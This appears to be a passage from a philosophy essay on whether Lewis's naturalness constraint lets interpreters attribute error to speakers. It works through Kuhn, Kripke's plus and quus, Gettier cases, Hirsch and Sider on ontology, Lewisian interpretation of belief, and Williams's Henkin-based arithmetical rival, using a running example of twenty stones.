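In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn offers a rival to both views. Students learn what "mass" means partly by learning that force equals mass times acceleration, so they learn about the word and the world at once. Kuhn concludes that some statements of an old theory cannot be expressed in a language suited to its successor, so an interpreter who tries to mark them true or false in modern terms misreads them. In an earlier passage, which *Meaning spaces* quotes, Kuhn wrote that the referents of Newtonian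 and Einsteinian terms are "by no means identical", since Newtonian mass is conserved and Einsteinian mass can turn into energy.

This view makes it hard to say how relativity corrected Newtonian physics, because a correction has to deny something that the other side asserted. New predictions help, because some of them contradict Newtonian ones. Suppose a spacecraft sets off with the acceleration of a falling stone on Earth, and its engine keeps pushing equally hard. On Newtonian principles it will catch up in about two years with a flash of light that left at the same moment, but according to relativity it never will. The prediction does not contain the word "mass", and Kuhn himself says that students need words for bodies and their positions before they can learn Newton's vocabulary. So an interpreter can say that the Newtonian physicist is wrong about the spacecraft without deciding what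 "mass" stood for.

### Plus and quus

Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), raised the same problem about a single person's arithmetic. Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant quus, a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Plus and quus agree on all 3,249 sums of two numbers from 0 to 56, so her past answers fit both, but if she meant quus, she should have answered 5.

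Suppose she does answer 5. She has made one mistake if we interpret her as meaning "plus", but none if we interpret her as meaning "quus", just as the speaker with the stones was right about everything under the interpretation "gold or stone 10".

Kripke argued that what she was disposed to answer before anyone asked can't settle what she meant by "plus", because people's dispositions include dispositions to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry will answer 115 when asked for 68 + 57. If "plus" stood for whatever function matched a person's dispositions, this person would be computing a strange function correctly, and nobody could ever add wrongly. Counting only the answers she would give if she made no mistakes doesn't help, because which answers are mistakes depends on what she means. Some numbers are also too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, so nobody is disposed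 to give an answer about them.

The speaker's dispositions to correct herself are more useful. If she checks her working and takes back her answer of 115, an interpreter has reason to call it a slip. But she may again forget to carry when she checks, so the interpreter still has to decide which changes of mind to count, as with the forged certificate for stone 10.

Naturalness gives a reason to prefer "plus". Addition can be defined from counting. Adding 0 to a number leaves it unchanged, and each time the second number goes up by one, so does the total. A definition of quus needs all of this and also a cut-off at 57 and the answer 5. As with "grue", the comparison assumes a starting vocabulary in which quus is not already basic. Weatherson says in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis’s Theory of Meaning* that Lewis regarded Kripke's puzzle and Goodman's as the same. On Weatherson's account,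 naturalness matters because it affects what it is reasonable to believe, and an interpreter should prefer to find the speaker reasonable. This account suits arithmetic better than a direct appeal to physics does, since sums do not resemble one another the way lumps of gold do.

But the preference for addition can mislead an interpreter. Suppose a railway clerk says that 9 plus 5 is 2, because five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. An interpreter who had heard only sums that came to 12 or less would expect 14 and call the answer wrong. The interpreter could discover the error by learning that the clerk stands by the answer, other clerks agree with it, and passengers who rely on it catch their trains. A shopkeeper who charged £5 for two items priced at £68 and £57 would have no such support, and would probably admit the mistake on counting the till. But if the shopkeeper gave answers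 like this every day and defended them, the shopkeeper's usage would eventually favour quus.

### Gettier's cases

The main case in Weatherson's 2003 paper is the word "knows". Many philosophers once thought that knowledge is justified true belief, meaning a true belief that the believer has good reason to hold. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples. In a similar case, a reliable assayer certifies that stone 3 is gold, and a buyer believes the certificate. The assayer mixed up the papers and was describing another stone, but stone 3 happens to be gold. The buyer's belief is true and justified, yet most people judge that the buyer does not know that stone 3 is gold. Most philosophers gave up the theory because of such cases.

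Weatherson argues that our judgments about Gettier cases might be mistaken. Defining knowledge as justified true belief uses a short list of simple and important features. Rival definitions agree with more of our judgments but need complicated conditions, and decades of failed attempts to define knowledge suggest to Weatherson that no other fairly natural relation closely fits our use of the word. If so, "knows" may stand for justified true belief even though people keep refusing to apply it in Gettier cases. A philosopher who started applying it there would be correcting a mistake, not changing the word's meaning. Weatherson claims only that this is possible, "although perhaps not likely".

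The opposite reading keeps the judgments and lets "knows" stand for something less natural. Weatherson thinks this would make too many disputes verbal. If one community counts Gettier cases as knowledge and another does not, and no natural relation settles the matter, each community probably speaks truly in its own language. People do not usually treat arguments about knowledge as verbal. Weatherson mentions a 2001 study by Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, who reported that not everyone shares the usual judgment about Gettier cases. Later studies in several countries mostly failed to find the differences they described.

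The evidence from correction goes against Weatherson. When chemists tell people that stone 10 is pyrite, people stop calling it gold. When philosophers tell people that the buyer's belief is justified and true, most still deny that the buyer knows. Deference to specialists does not help Weatherson either, because they share the judgment. *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting* describes a strong norm in the field that theories of knowledge must stay close to such judgments. Weatherson could answer that all this evidence concerns fit, which he already concedes. That is fair, but naturalness must then outweigh a usage that people have kept after full explanation, which it did not have to do for gold.

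Peter Klein suggested to Weatherson another way to defend the judgments. A justified true belief may be justified, in some sense, because it is true, or it may be both justified and true by coincidence. If these are unrelated ways of being a justified true belief, the category is a disjunction, like "gold or stone 10", and is not very natural. Weatherson found this argument compelling at first sight. It uses the counterexamples to show that the theory is less natural than it seemed, which doesn't require treating intuition as infallible. *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* assesses Weatherson's defence and offers a new one, but still concludes that knowledge is not justified true belief.

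### How many things are in the row?

If asked how many things there are in the row of twenty stones, ignoring anything smaller than a stone, most people will say twenty. A universalist, who believes that any two or more things make up a further thing, will say 1,048,575, one for each way of choosing at least one stone. They agree about where each stone is, what it weighs and what it is made of.

Eli Hirsch argued in *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense* (2005) that disputes of this kind are merely verbal, because each side can interpret the other as speaking truly in a language of its own. The person who counts twenty can say that, in the universalist's language, "There is something made of stones 1 and 20" is true as long as stones 1 and 20 exist. The universalist can take "There are only twenty things" to be about everyday things. Charity then gives neither side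 a reason to call the other mistaken.

A drawback of this reading is that both sides believe they are speaking English and reject the suggestion that they are talking past each other. Hirsch thinks the common-sense view is true in ordinary English, so a charitable interpreter can make the universalist's claims true only by assigning them to a separate language that the universalist never meant to speak.

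Sider replied in *Ontological Realism* (2009) that an interpreter must weigh charity against naturalness here too. If one meaning of "there is" matches the structure of the world better than the others, both sides may be using the phrase with that meaning, in which case at least one of them is wrong. Williams explains that Sider extends the distinction between natural and unnatural from properties to every category of word. We can then imagine a language, Ontologese, in which every expression stands for something perfectly natural. If ordinary usage ties the English "there is" to some other meaning, philosophers can agree to argue in Ontologese instead.

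Sider does not think that every dispute has an answer of this kind. *Dasgupta's Detonation* (Sider 2022) discusses Karen Bennett's example of a bar that sells a sour apple liqueur drink as a "martini", to the disgust of purists. The word would serve the same purpose in the language whether or not it applied to the drink. So whether the drink is a martini is not an objective question, even if research on English usage would answer it. Sider contrasts this with an imaginary debate over whether there is lithium on Mars, where the planet has exactly one lithium atom. If "lithium" meant "lithium-minus", a term defined to exclude that atom, "There is lithium on Mars" would be false. But the question is still objective, and on the account Sider set out in 2011, this is because lithium is more natural than lithium-minus.

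So Hirsch and Sider disagree about whether the count of stones is like the question about martinis or the question about lithium. In Sider's imaginary case a probe could find the atom, but no test would show that stones 1 and 20 make up a third thing. Neither side in the dispute about the stones expects to retract anything or makes a prediction that the other denies, and they recognise no common experts. Lorentz and Einstein also agreed about what experiments would show, so the lack of a test does not prove that a dispute is verbal. But their theories differed about the structure of space and time, and Bell hoped to use that difference elsewhere in physics. The dispute about the stones has no comparable use, and Sider's argument depends almost entirely on the naturalness of one meaning of "there is". Hirsch's reading is therefore better supported here than a similar reading of the dispute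 about simultaneity would be.

### The risk of finding too much error

If naturalness counts for enough, an interpreter can say that almost anyone is wrong. According to relativity, if no signal could travel from either of two events to the other, this is true in every frame. By a physicist's standards, this relation is therefore more natural than simultaneity in a chosen frame. If "simultaneous" stood for it, the old claim that simultaneity does not depend on the observer would even be true. But light takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth from the Sun, so an eruption on the Sun five minutes ago would be simultaneous with the present moment on Earth, and so would one five minutes from now. Everyone who ever thought otherwise would have been wrong. This reading is the more natural one, so an interpreter has to appeal to usage to reject it.

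The same danger arises with "there is". Some philosophers hold that particles never make up anything larger, so strictly there are no stones, only particles arranged in the shape of stones. If they are right about the most natural meaning of "there is", and everyone uses the phrase with that meaning, then nearly everything people have said about stones, tables and boats is false. Philosophers can avoid this result by conducting their dispute in Ontologese, but only because naturalness then no longer settles what ordinary speakers mean.

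Williams notes that it is odd that, on Lewis's account, the referents of ancient Roman words depend on how they relate to mass, charge and whatever else physicists eventually discover. The Romans knew about none of these things. This dependence is tolerable for "aurum" (gold), because Romans cared about telling the metal from its imitations. It is less plausible for words that people used to sort things for other purposes.

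It is not clear that people who said "Whales are fish" were saying something false, though Weatherson treats it as a platitude that they were. English speakers once used "fish" for almost any animal that lived in water, a use that still survives in "shellfish" and "starfish", and in that sense a whale is a fish. Some of them meant to defer to naturalists and gave up that use when corrected, so an interpreter can reasonably call them mistaken. Others did not defer. Ishmael, the narrator of Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick*, knows that whales have lungs and warm blood and still defines the whale as "a spouting fish with a horizontal tail". An interpreter who says he is wrong about whales has to insist that his word stands for the zoologist's category, even though he has considered that category and declined to use it.

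Kuhn's experience as a historian suggests that such verdicts often go wrong. Readers of old scientific texts used to blame absurd passages on ignorance or superstition. Kuhn allows that they were occasionally right, but he found that the absurdity more often came from misreading. The word that translators of Aristotle render as "motion" covers not just change of place but any change from one state to another, including recovery from an illness. Change of place is the more useful category for modern physics, but a reader who imposes it on Aristotle will find one foolish mistake after another. Max Planck's early papers are easy to misread in the same way. Kuhn argues that before 1907, Planck's "energy element" was a mental division of a continuous range of energies, not an indivisible packet of energy. Reading the later discovery into the phrase gives it a more important referent but makes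 nearby passages nonsensical.

Kuhn takes the apparent errors in these cases as a sign that the reader has misunderstood the vocabulary, because they come in groups and involve the same few words. The speaker with the stones, by contrast, made one odd assertion, about a lump of pyrite that would fool most people, and would withdraw it after a chemical test.

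## Does the argument hold for beliefs as well as for words?

Once an interpreter knows what "gold" means, a chemical test can show that "Stone 10 is gold" is false, but it does not show that the speaker believes anything false. A museum guide who reads the sentence aloud from a card without understanding the language says something false about stone 10 but has no opinion about what it is made of. The speaker with the stones is mistaken only if the speaker believes that stone 10 is gold, and that belief must get its content from something other than the sentence used to report it.

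Lewis took up this question in the closing pages of *New Work for a Theory of Universals*. He had just answered Putnam on Putnam's own terms, but he conceded that those terms were odd, because Putnam had considered only "the language of the encyclopedia" and ignored the people who use language to talk to one another. He therefore set language aside and asked what gives beliefs and desires their content, though he expected the problem of the interpreter's excessive freedom to return in a new form.

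### Labelling states by their causes and effects

Lewis's interpreter begins with a person's inner states, which are probably brain states, and knows what causes each state and what each state causes. The interpreter has to label each one, for example as a belief that it is raining or a desire for soup. Elliott compares these labels to the numbers we use for temperatures. The numbers are useful because "greater than" among numbers matches "hotter than" among temperatures. Contents, such as "that it is raining", likewise help us keep track of how mental states affect one another, and we can use them without accepting that the brain contains sentences.

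The main rules for labelling are what Lewis called principles of fit, where "fit" means agreement with a state's causes and effects, not with what the person asserts. If a state is an intention to raise one's hand, it should typically make the hand go up. If round things in front of the eyes typically cause a state, that state is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round, and it should typically lead to the belief that something round is there.

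These rules connect perceptions to their usual causes, but otherwise do not favour interpretations that make a person's beliefs true. A false belief does not count against an interpretation the way a false assertion did, as long as the person's behaviour makes sense given that belief.

### How bent beliefs and bent desires cancel out

Behaviour depends on beliefs and desires together, so an interpreter can distort both in ways that compensate for each other. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, gives the example of Mary, who orders mushroom soup. Her order makes sense if she wants mushroom soup and thinks that ordering it will get her some, but it makes equally good sense if she wants a saucer of mud and thinks that this is how to get one. The second explanation becomes harder to defend when the soup arrives and she eats it without surprise. A more careful interpreter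 could say that she wanted soup that turns into a kangaroo whenever nobody is observing it, and that she believes she now has some. Nothing she sees will count against this. If she says that she wanted ordinary mushroom soup, the interpreter can reply that by "ordinary mushroom soup" she means the kind that turns into a kangaroo.

Lewis proved the general point for a simplified model of the mind. A possible world is a complete way things might have been, including everything that ever happens to the person. An interpretation gives each world a probability and a value. The probabilities represent the person's beliefs before any evidence, and the values represent the person's basic desires. The expected value of an action is the average value of the worlds in which the person performs it, weighted by their probabilities given the evidence so far. An interpretation fits if, whatever evidence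 the person received, they would choose an action with the highest expected value.

Lewis called two worlds equivalent if the person has the same evidence and behaves in the same way in both. Suppose the speaker with the stones can either lock stone 10 away or sell it for a fixed price, and will never learn the result of a test. Then a world in which they lock away gold is equivalent to one in which they lock away convincing pyrite. The bent interpretation in the table swaps the probabilities and values of equivalent worlds.

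| What happens | Ordinary probability | Ordinary value | Bent probability | Bent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker locks stone 10 away, and it is gold | 0.45 | 10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| The speaker locks stone 10 away, and it is pyrite | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 | 10 |
| The speaker sells stone 10, and it is gold | 0.45 | 6 | 0.05 | 6 |
| The speaker sells stone 10, and it is pyrite | 0.05 | 6 | 0.45 | 6 |

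On the ordinary interpretation, the speaker is 90 per cent confident that stone 10 is gold and wants to own gold. Locking it away has an expected value of (0.45 × 10 + 0.05 × 0) ÷ 0.5 = 9, and selling it has an expected value of 6, so the speaker locks it away. On the bent interpretation, the speaker is 90 per cent confident that the stone is pyrite and wants to own pyrite. The expected values are still 9 and 6, so the speaker still locks it away. But stone 10 is pyrite, so the bent interpretation replaces a false belief with a true one.

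The exchange works in general because neither evidence nor actions distinguish between equivalent worlds. New evidence rules out both of two equivalent worlds or neither, so it never changes their relative probability. An action also takes place in both or in neither. The expected value of an action therefore depends only on the total probability of each group of equivalent worlds and the average value within the group, and exchanging worlds inside a group changes neither.

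No test can expose the bent interpretation. A speaker who wanted pyrite would presumably not throw out a stone for failing a chemical test for gold, but a speaker who does so still fits the bent interpretation. Worlds in which the speaker sees the stone fail are not equivalent to worlds in which the speaker sees it pass, so the interpreter leaves their probabilities and values as they were. The speaker then has attitudes built in the same way as "grue", expecting and wanting gold wherever a test result will come to light and pyrite everywhere else.

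Lewis called his own simplifications "dire". The model leaves out intentions, changes in a person's basic values and the limits of human logic. He conjectured, but did not prove, that an interpreter could still construct bent pairings in a more realistic model.

### What a reasonable person would have thought

To exclude the bent pairings, Lewis presumed that people's attitudes are reasonable given the lives they have lived. According to Elliott, this presumption limits people's basic desires, so that nobody craves a saucer of mud for its own sake, and limits which hypotheses they find plausible before they have any evidence. It also counts against attitudes with gerrymandered contents, such as a desire to live a long time unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks.

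The bent account of the speaker fails by these standards. Suppose that most of the shiny yellow stones the speaker has seen tested were gold. A reasonable person would expect the same of untested ones, and their desire for stones to be gold would not depend on whether a test result was going to come to light. So the speaker believes that stone 10 is gold, and is wrong. Because both interpretations fit the speaker's behaviour equally well, the presumption only has to break a tie. Elliott stresses that this is its main role in Lewis's theory, where fit comes first. Unlike the interpreter of words, this interpreter does not need to decide how many false assertions to accept for a gain in naturalness.

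As in Lewis's 1974 theory, an interpreter may attribute a false belief to someone whose evidence would lead a reasonable person to the same belief. This condition covers even a counterfeit that no human test could distinguish from gold. A world that contains the counterfeit is equivalent to one that contains gold instead, so an interpreter can't tell from behaviour which world the speaker believes is actual. But the reasonable belief is that the counterfeit is gold, so the interpreter may attribute that false belief to the speaker.

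If the speaker has watched stone 10 fail a test and still calls it "gold", the interpreter has some reason to suspect a slip, a lie or an unusual use of the word. But people can also hold unreasonable beliefs, and Elliott shows that Lewis expected only modest rationality from them. Lewis also interpreted a person's states, like those of the defective calculator, by the role such states usually play in others of the same kind. Karl may therefore believe himself a fool even though nothing in his own behaviour suggests it. For the same reason, the speaker could still falsely believe that stone 10 is gold.

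The reading "gold or stone 10" is much less of a threat as the content of a belief than as the meaning of a word. Lewis's contents are true or false at whole possible worlds, and stone 10 is "gold or stone 10" in every world where it exists, so believing that it is would give the speaker no reason to value it. The interpreter would also have to attribute to the speaker a desire for stone 10 whatever it was made of, and a speaker who would throw it out after a failed test has no such desire.

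Lewis gave a similar answer to Kripke's puzzle about "plus". Someone faced with enormous numbers might put the homework aside and complain that it was too hard, rather than add or follow the quus rule. Such a person still intends to add, because addition is the default when nothing in the person's mind or behaviour favours either. To intend to compute quus, the person would have to say or think something that made addition a poor fit.

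### Does naturalness do the work, or reasonableness?

Lewis held that being fairly natural is part of what qualifies something as the content of a thought. He did not regard the presumption as a psychological discovery about which properties people happen to favour. To discover that, an interpreter would first have to find out what people think without using the presumption, and Lewis saw no way to do so.

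Schwarz is not convinced that interpreters need a general principle of this kind. Everyday psychology might need only particular rules, such as the rule that people do not believe soup turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. He also suspects that ordinary assumptions about what people want and expect would rule out most bent interpretations. But an interpreter can invent bent pairings faster than anyone can list them, so particular rules seem insufficient without some general standard of reasonableness.

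That standard may not be naturalness in the metaphysical sense, though. On the bent interpretation in the table, the speaker believes that stone 10 is pyrite, and being pyrite is a natural property. The belief is objectionable because it goes against the speaker's evidence. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, raises a related difficulty. Naturalness can limit what each predicate stands for in a theory made of sentences. But Lewis did not assume that people think in sentences, and if the content of a belief is a set of possible worlds, it has no predicates to constrain. Stalnaker considers allowing only sets of worlds that some theory with natural predicates could pick out. He doubts this would help, because beliefs and desires that pass the test could still be bent to compensate for each other.

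Weatherson responds to this kind of problem by distinguishing the metaphysical naturalness that Lewis described from an epistemic kind. A property is natural in the epistemic sense if people can reasonably project it from observed cases to new ones. Colours play little part in the laws of nature, but people generalise about them easily. Being an electron is highly natural in the metaphysical sense, yet Weatherson thinks people could not reasonably generalise about electrons unless they already knew that it was.

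Weatherson argues that Lewis's theory of thought needs the epistemic sort of naturalness. Everything in a world where all emeralds are green has the property of being in such a world, so sharing that property does not make things alike in any interesting way. The same is true of being in a world where all emeralds are grue. The two properties are about equally natural in the metaphysical sense, but the belief that all emeralds are green needs much less evidence to be reasonable than the belief that all are grue. Weatherson adds that without some such difference nobody could learn from experience, because the emeralds seen so far would support every prediction about the next one equally.

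The case for saying that a speaker's beliefs are wrong therefore depends less on Lewis's metaphysics than the case about words does. Someone who denied that the world itself ranks properties could still accept that some conclusions are reasonable on given evidence and others are not. But the interpreter has to assume a standard of reasonable belief, which physics does not supply.

### Karla and the limits of decision theory

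Lewis's simplified model comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson deny that decision theory can determine what anyone believes. They imagine an interpreter who knows all the physical facts about a woman called Karla and tries to work out her beliefs from her preferences. In the argument they attribute to Lewis and Davidson, the interpreter relies on a theorem that Ethan Bolker proved for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. If Karla's preferences obey certain axioms, some assignment of probabilities and desirabilities will represent them, but so will many others.

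One of their examples compares two prospects, in which Karla has a successful career and it snows in London or in Copenhagen in December 2020. Her preferences fix only the product of each prospect's probability and its desirability, on a scale where something certain to be true has a desirability of zero. Suppose the products are 0.60 for London and 0.32 for Copenhagen. Both of these assignments then represent her preferences:

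| Prospect | Probability (A) | Desirability (A) | Probability (B) | Desirability (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow in London and a successful career | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.42 | 1.43 |
| Snow in Copenhagen and a successful career | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.384 | 0.83 |

To get assignment B, the interpreter adds a fifth of the product to each probability and divides the product by the result. Doing this for every prospect preserves all of Karla's preferences, as long as she doesn't consider any prospect so bad that its new probability would be negative. But she thinks the Copenhagen prospect is more likely than the London one on assignment A, and less likely on assignment B.

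Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that each way of narrowing the choice fails. Leonard Savage's stricter axioms yield a single set of probabilities, but they require preferences about impossible acts. One such act would have the same outcome whether a meteorite killed everyone soon or humanity survived for another 200,000 years. James Joyce's version adds facts about which propositions Karla is more confident of, but the interpreter is trying to discover those facts. Naturalness does not help either, because snow in London is no less natural than snow in Copenhagen.

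Elliott replies that Lewis never said preferences alone determine beliefs. Lewis's interpreter also considers what Karl would do if he received evidence that he never in fact receives. For example, a man may be afraid of clowns because he would run if he saw a red nose and silly shoes, even if he never sees them. The interpreter also asks which opinions are reasonable. If Karla had studied weather records that showed more snow in Copenhagen, that would be a reason to prefer assignment A.

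Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that an interpreter can't use Karla's evidence without already knowing how she understands it and what she believed beforehand. Elliott answers that the interpreter works out her experiences, beliefs and desires together, and each part of the interpretation limits the others. This answers the charge of circularity, but it does not prove that only one interpretation will be left, and Lewis only sketched the principles that are supposed to guarantee this.

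The speaker with the stones is easier to interpret than Karla. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson make an exception for propositions that a person is almost certain of, because rival assignments nearly agree about them. So an interpreter can attribute a confident mistake about stone 10 without knowing the exact probabilities. A hesitant opinion is harder to classify, since it may count as a belief on one assignment and not on another.

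### What Lewis himself held

Schwarz and Weatherson hold that Lewis meant naturalness to affect words only through thought, and several of Lewis's texts support this reading. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis remarked that it would be better to begin with beliefs, and he added a footnote referring readers to the closing pages of *New Work*. By 1975, before he began to use natural properties, he had explained linguistic meaning through convention, and he never announced that he had replaced that account. Schwarz adds that Lewis's 1986 summary of his philosophy of language does not mention naturalness.

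On this reading, the speaker has a false belief about stone 10 and, by following an ordinary convention, makes a false assertion. Williams explains that conventions pair each sentence with the conditions under which it is true, whereas global descriptivism pairs sentences directly with truth or falsity. The interpreter therefore needs no separate rule about what predicates stand for.

Conventions also involve hearers, which rules out some strange readings that assertions alone would allow. In Weatherson's example, O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge" and Daniels walks to the fridge. If the sentence expressed a truth about some mathematical structure, O'Leary's remark would give Daniels no reason to go there. Similarly, a buyer who pays a high price on hearing "Stone 10 is gold" has learned nothing useful if "gold" means "gold or stone 10".

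This reading still allows for false beliefs and the false assertions that express them, but it makes it harder to say that a whole community misapplies a word it fully understands. Schwarz imagines introducing the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. If naturalness acted directly on predicates, "poiu" might secretly stand for members of the administration alone. Schwarz replies that if people use a sentence to communicate one thing, and expect one another to do so, it cannot secretly mean something else. By the same reasoning, if everyone expects "knows" not to apply in Gettier cases, people are right not to apply it there. Weatherson still accepts applying naturalness directly to a single predicate as a heuristic when the interpreter understands the rest of the language, but a heuristic could not override expectations that everyone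 shares.

Schwarz finds one other use of naturalness in Lewis's account of language. No convention covers sentences too long for anyone to use, so Lewis took their truth conditions from the most natural extension of the rules for shorter sentences. He thus used naturalness to choose between grammars, but the choice affects only sentences that nobody will ever utter, so it can't show that any actual speaker is wrong.

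Janssen-Lauret and MacBride (2019), in *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism*, defend the opposite view. In the passages that *Lewis on magnetism* quotes, they argue that Lewis "meant what he said" to Putnam and that naturalness constrains both thought and the reference of words. Lewis's earlier work explained the truth conditions of whole sentences but not what individual words stand for, and they think his reply to Putnam filled that gap. They also cite his letters, including one from 2001 in which he wrote that fairly determinate content requires reference magnetism. Schwarz answers that Lewis would say just this if naturalness affected language through thought. In a 1988 letter about Putnam's argument, Lewis said that he, like Putnam, was ignoring the difference between interpreting thought and interpreting language.

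The reading on which thought comes first is more likely, given the order in which Lewis developed his views and his directions to the reader. The letters do not settle the question, however, and the footnote in *Many, but Almost One* still favours Janssen-Lauret and MacBride's reading.

If Lewis accepted the direct constraint as he stated it to Putnam, his argument about words stands, though it still depends on how much weight naturalness has against fit. The result is different if naturalness merely fills a gap in his earlier account. If conventions have already fixed the truth conditions of every sentence, choosing more natural referents for the words can't change which sentences are true, just as shuffling the stones couldn't. "Stone 10 is gold" is then false because of the convention and the stone's composition, whatever "gold" stands for.

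## Where does the naturalness constraint fail or need replacing?

If naturalness acts directly on words, "Stone 10 is gold" is false only when the reading "gold" scores better than every reading that makes the sentence true. The rivals so far have mostly been ordinary readings with an added change or exception, which always lowered their score. In *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, Williams builds a rival from scratch, on which speakers' words stand for numbers and their whole theory is true. In some possible worlds this reading would score better than the ordinary one, and the speakers' theory would again contain no errors.

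### From sentences to numbers

The objection uses Lewis's own standard of simplicity. Suppose two physical theories agree about everything that ever happens, but one contains an extra law about what atoms would do if they travelled faster than light, which no atom ever does. Lewis thought that laws only summarise particular events, so he could not say that the extra law gets any event wrong, but he could reject it because it makes the theory longer without making it more informative. Williams treats a needlessly complicated interpretation in the same way. If the shortest definition of a predicate's ordinary extension takes *n* symbols, the obvious definition of a permuted extension takes at least *n* + 1, because it has to describe the permutation too.

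Naturalness does not guarantee that one reading will be simplest. For example, exchanging the two square roots of −1 changes nothing in the arithmetic of complex numbers, so neither reading is simpler. But such ties are rare, and Williams accepts that Lewis has a good answer to permutations in general.

The new rival comes from a proof that the logician Leon Henkin published in 1949, which shows how to build a model for any consistent theory out of the theory's own vocabulary. Williams illustrates it with a theory of two sentences, "Something is a dog" and "Something is not a dog". The builder invents a name for each "something" and adds "Fido is a dog" and "Betsy is not a dog". The builder then settles every question the theory leaves open by adding either a sentence or its negation, without causing a contradiction. For example, the theory leaves open whether there is a third thing, so the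 builder may add that there is not. A richer theory may then need more names, in which case the builder repeats the process, infinitely often if necessary.

The enlarged theory determines how to interpret its own words. Each name stands for itself, or for a group of names if the theory treats several as names of one thing. "Dog" applies to "Fido", because the theory contains "Fido is a dog", but not to "Betsy". Other objects could play the same role, so Williams replaces the names with numbers. "Fido" becomes a name for 0, "Betsy" becomes a name for 1, and "dog" applies only to 0.

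The same method works for the twenty stones. Let "stone 1" name the number 1, "stone 2" the number 2, and so on, and let "gold" apply to the numbers below 11. All twenty of the speaker's assertions are then true, including "Stone 10 is gold", whatever a chemical test would show. If the speaker has said nothing about stone 21, the builder decides whether "Stone 21 is gold" is true, whatever the stone is made of.

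The arithmetical reading is not a permutation of the ordinary one, so sentences that are false on the ordinary reading may be true on this one. This makes it a more threatening rival than a permutation, because Lewis wanted naturalness to make some sentences false, as *Lewis on magnetism* emphasises. Its description also does not contain the ordinary reading plus something extra, so it need not be longer than the description of the ordinary reading.

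### Worlds in which the numbers win

To compare the two lengths, Williams imagines a cautious community whose total theory could be true even if only finitely many things existed. Its members take no view, for example, on whether space is infinitely divisible. The arithmetical reading needs only finitely many numbers, so an interpreter can define each predicate by listing the numbers it applies to. Suppose the theory has 1,000 predicates and 100 numbers are enough to make it true. If each number counts as basic, no list needs more than 99 uses of "or", and the whole reading needs at most 99,000 connectives. Words for relations would need longer but still finite lists.

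The length of these lists depends on what people say, not on physics, but the length of the ordinary reading does depend on physics because it must define words like "human" and "gold" in terms of fundamental properties. Suppose the ordinary definitions take 60,000 connectives in a world where quarks are fundamental. Now imagine a world that differs only in that its quarks consist of smaller particles. People there say the same things, so the lists are unchanged, but every ordinary definition is longer. If the extra layer doubles their length, the ordinary reading takes 120,000 connectives, which is more than the list-based reading takes. If one extra layer is not enough to make the ordinary reading longer, we can imagine a world with more layers. Williams calls these worlds Pythagorean, after the ancient school that held that all things are numbers. Some third reading might be shorter than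 both, but it would be just as bizarre as the list-based one.

Mistakes make the ordinary reading's position worse. Williams assumes that it makes the whole theory true. If it makes *F* assertions false and takes *C* connectives, its score by the earlier rule is *F* + *w* × *C*. An arithmetical reading with *m* connectives makes nothing false and scores *w* × *m*, so it wins whenever

*F* > *w* × (*m* − *C*).

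With 60,000 and 99,000 connectives and a weight of ½, more than 19,500 mistakes would be enough, even without an extra layer of particles. An interpreter using the constraint would then stop finding errors in exactly the speakers who had made the most.

Williams draws unwelcome conclusions from this theory. People in a Pythagorean world would live as we do, in surroundings that look and behave like ours, but their names for one another would refer to numbers. Our own world might be Pythagorean, since nobody knows how long the definitions are. Even if it is not, we have no reason to be confident of that, so on this theory we do not know what our words mean.

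The objection assumes that an interpretation fits if it makes a body of sentences true, and Williams does not claim that it refutes Lewis's account of conventions. On the arithmetical reading, "Stone 10 is gold" is true whatever the stone contains. A convention of saying the sentence only when one believes that the stone is gold gives it a truth condition that depends on the stone, so the arithmetical reading does not fit. Williams warns that a similar argument might still work against conventions. In *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, he considers more detailed conventions, under which people say "That square is red" only if they have a belief with that square and redness as its parts. These would leave an interpreter very little freedom, but we would then have to explain how beliefs acquire such parts.

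### Replies from Bays and Drobňák

Timothy Bays replied to Williams in *The Problem with Charlie* (2007), in the same issue of the *Philosophical Review*. Williams reports an objection Bays raised in discussion, that nobody seems able to apply the construction to their own language. There are infinitely many numbers, so no finite collection can make true the total theory of someone who believes in them, and someone who doesn't believe in them can't use them to build an interpretation.

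Williams concedes this, but points out that two people who accept arithmetic can still apply the construction to a third person who has no opinion about arithmetic. Bays's objection therefore does not help with the speaker who sorted the stones, whose words someone else is interpreting. It may not protect the interpreter's own language either. Williams mentions, for another purpose, Paul Bernays's result that a formula of arithmetic can describe a model of Henkin's kind. This result appears to make the finite lists unnecessary. If a finite set of sentences, or a mechanical rule, generates someone's theory, a finite formula can describe an infinite model of it, and the formula's length still does not depend on physics.

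Drobňák (2022), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, objects to the comparison of definition lengths. Williams shows that the arithmetical reading fits the theory equally well whatever lies beneath the quarks. But its degree of naturalness need not be the same in all those worlds, because that depends on its definition in fundamental terms, which for Lewis come from physics. Drobňák argues that if the reading has no connection with physical properties, it has no degree of naturalness and cannot be compared with other readings in that respect.

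Williams foresaw part of this. In a note he supposes that mathematical words count as perfectly natural, or at least have finite definitions that stay the same from world to world. Drobňák replies that we would then be comparing different units, as if we measured one high jumper in centimetres and another in inches. Suppose the arithmetical reading takes 2,000 mathematical connectives and the ordinary reading takes 2,500 physical ones. If the two kinds count equally, the arithmetical reading is more natural. If a physical connective counts for half a mathematical one, the ordinary reading is more natural, because its 2,500 connectives are equivalent to 1,250 mathematical ones. Nobody has given a conversion rule, so Drobňák requires all candidates to have definitions in the same fundamental terms.

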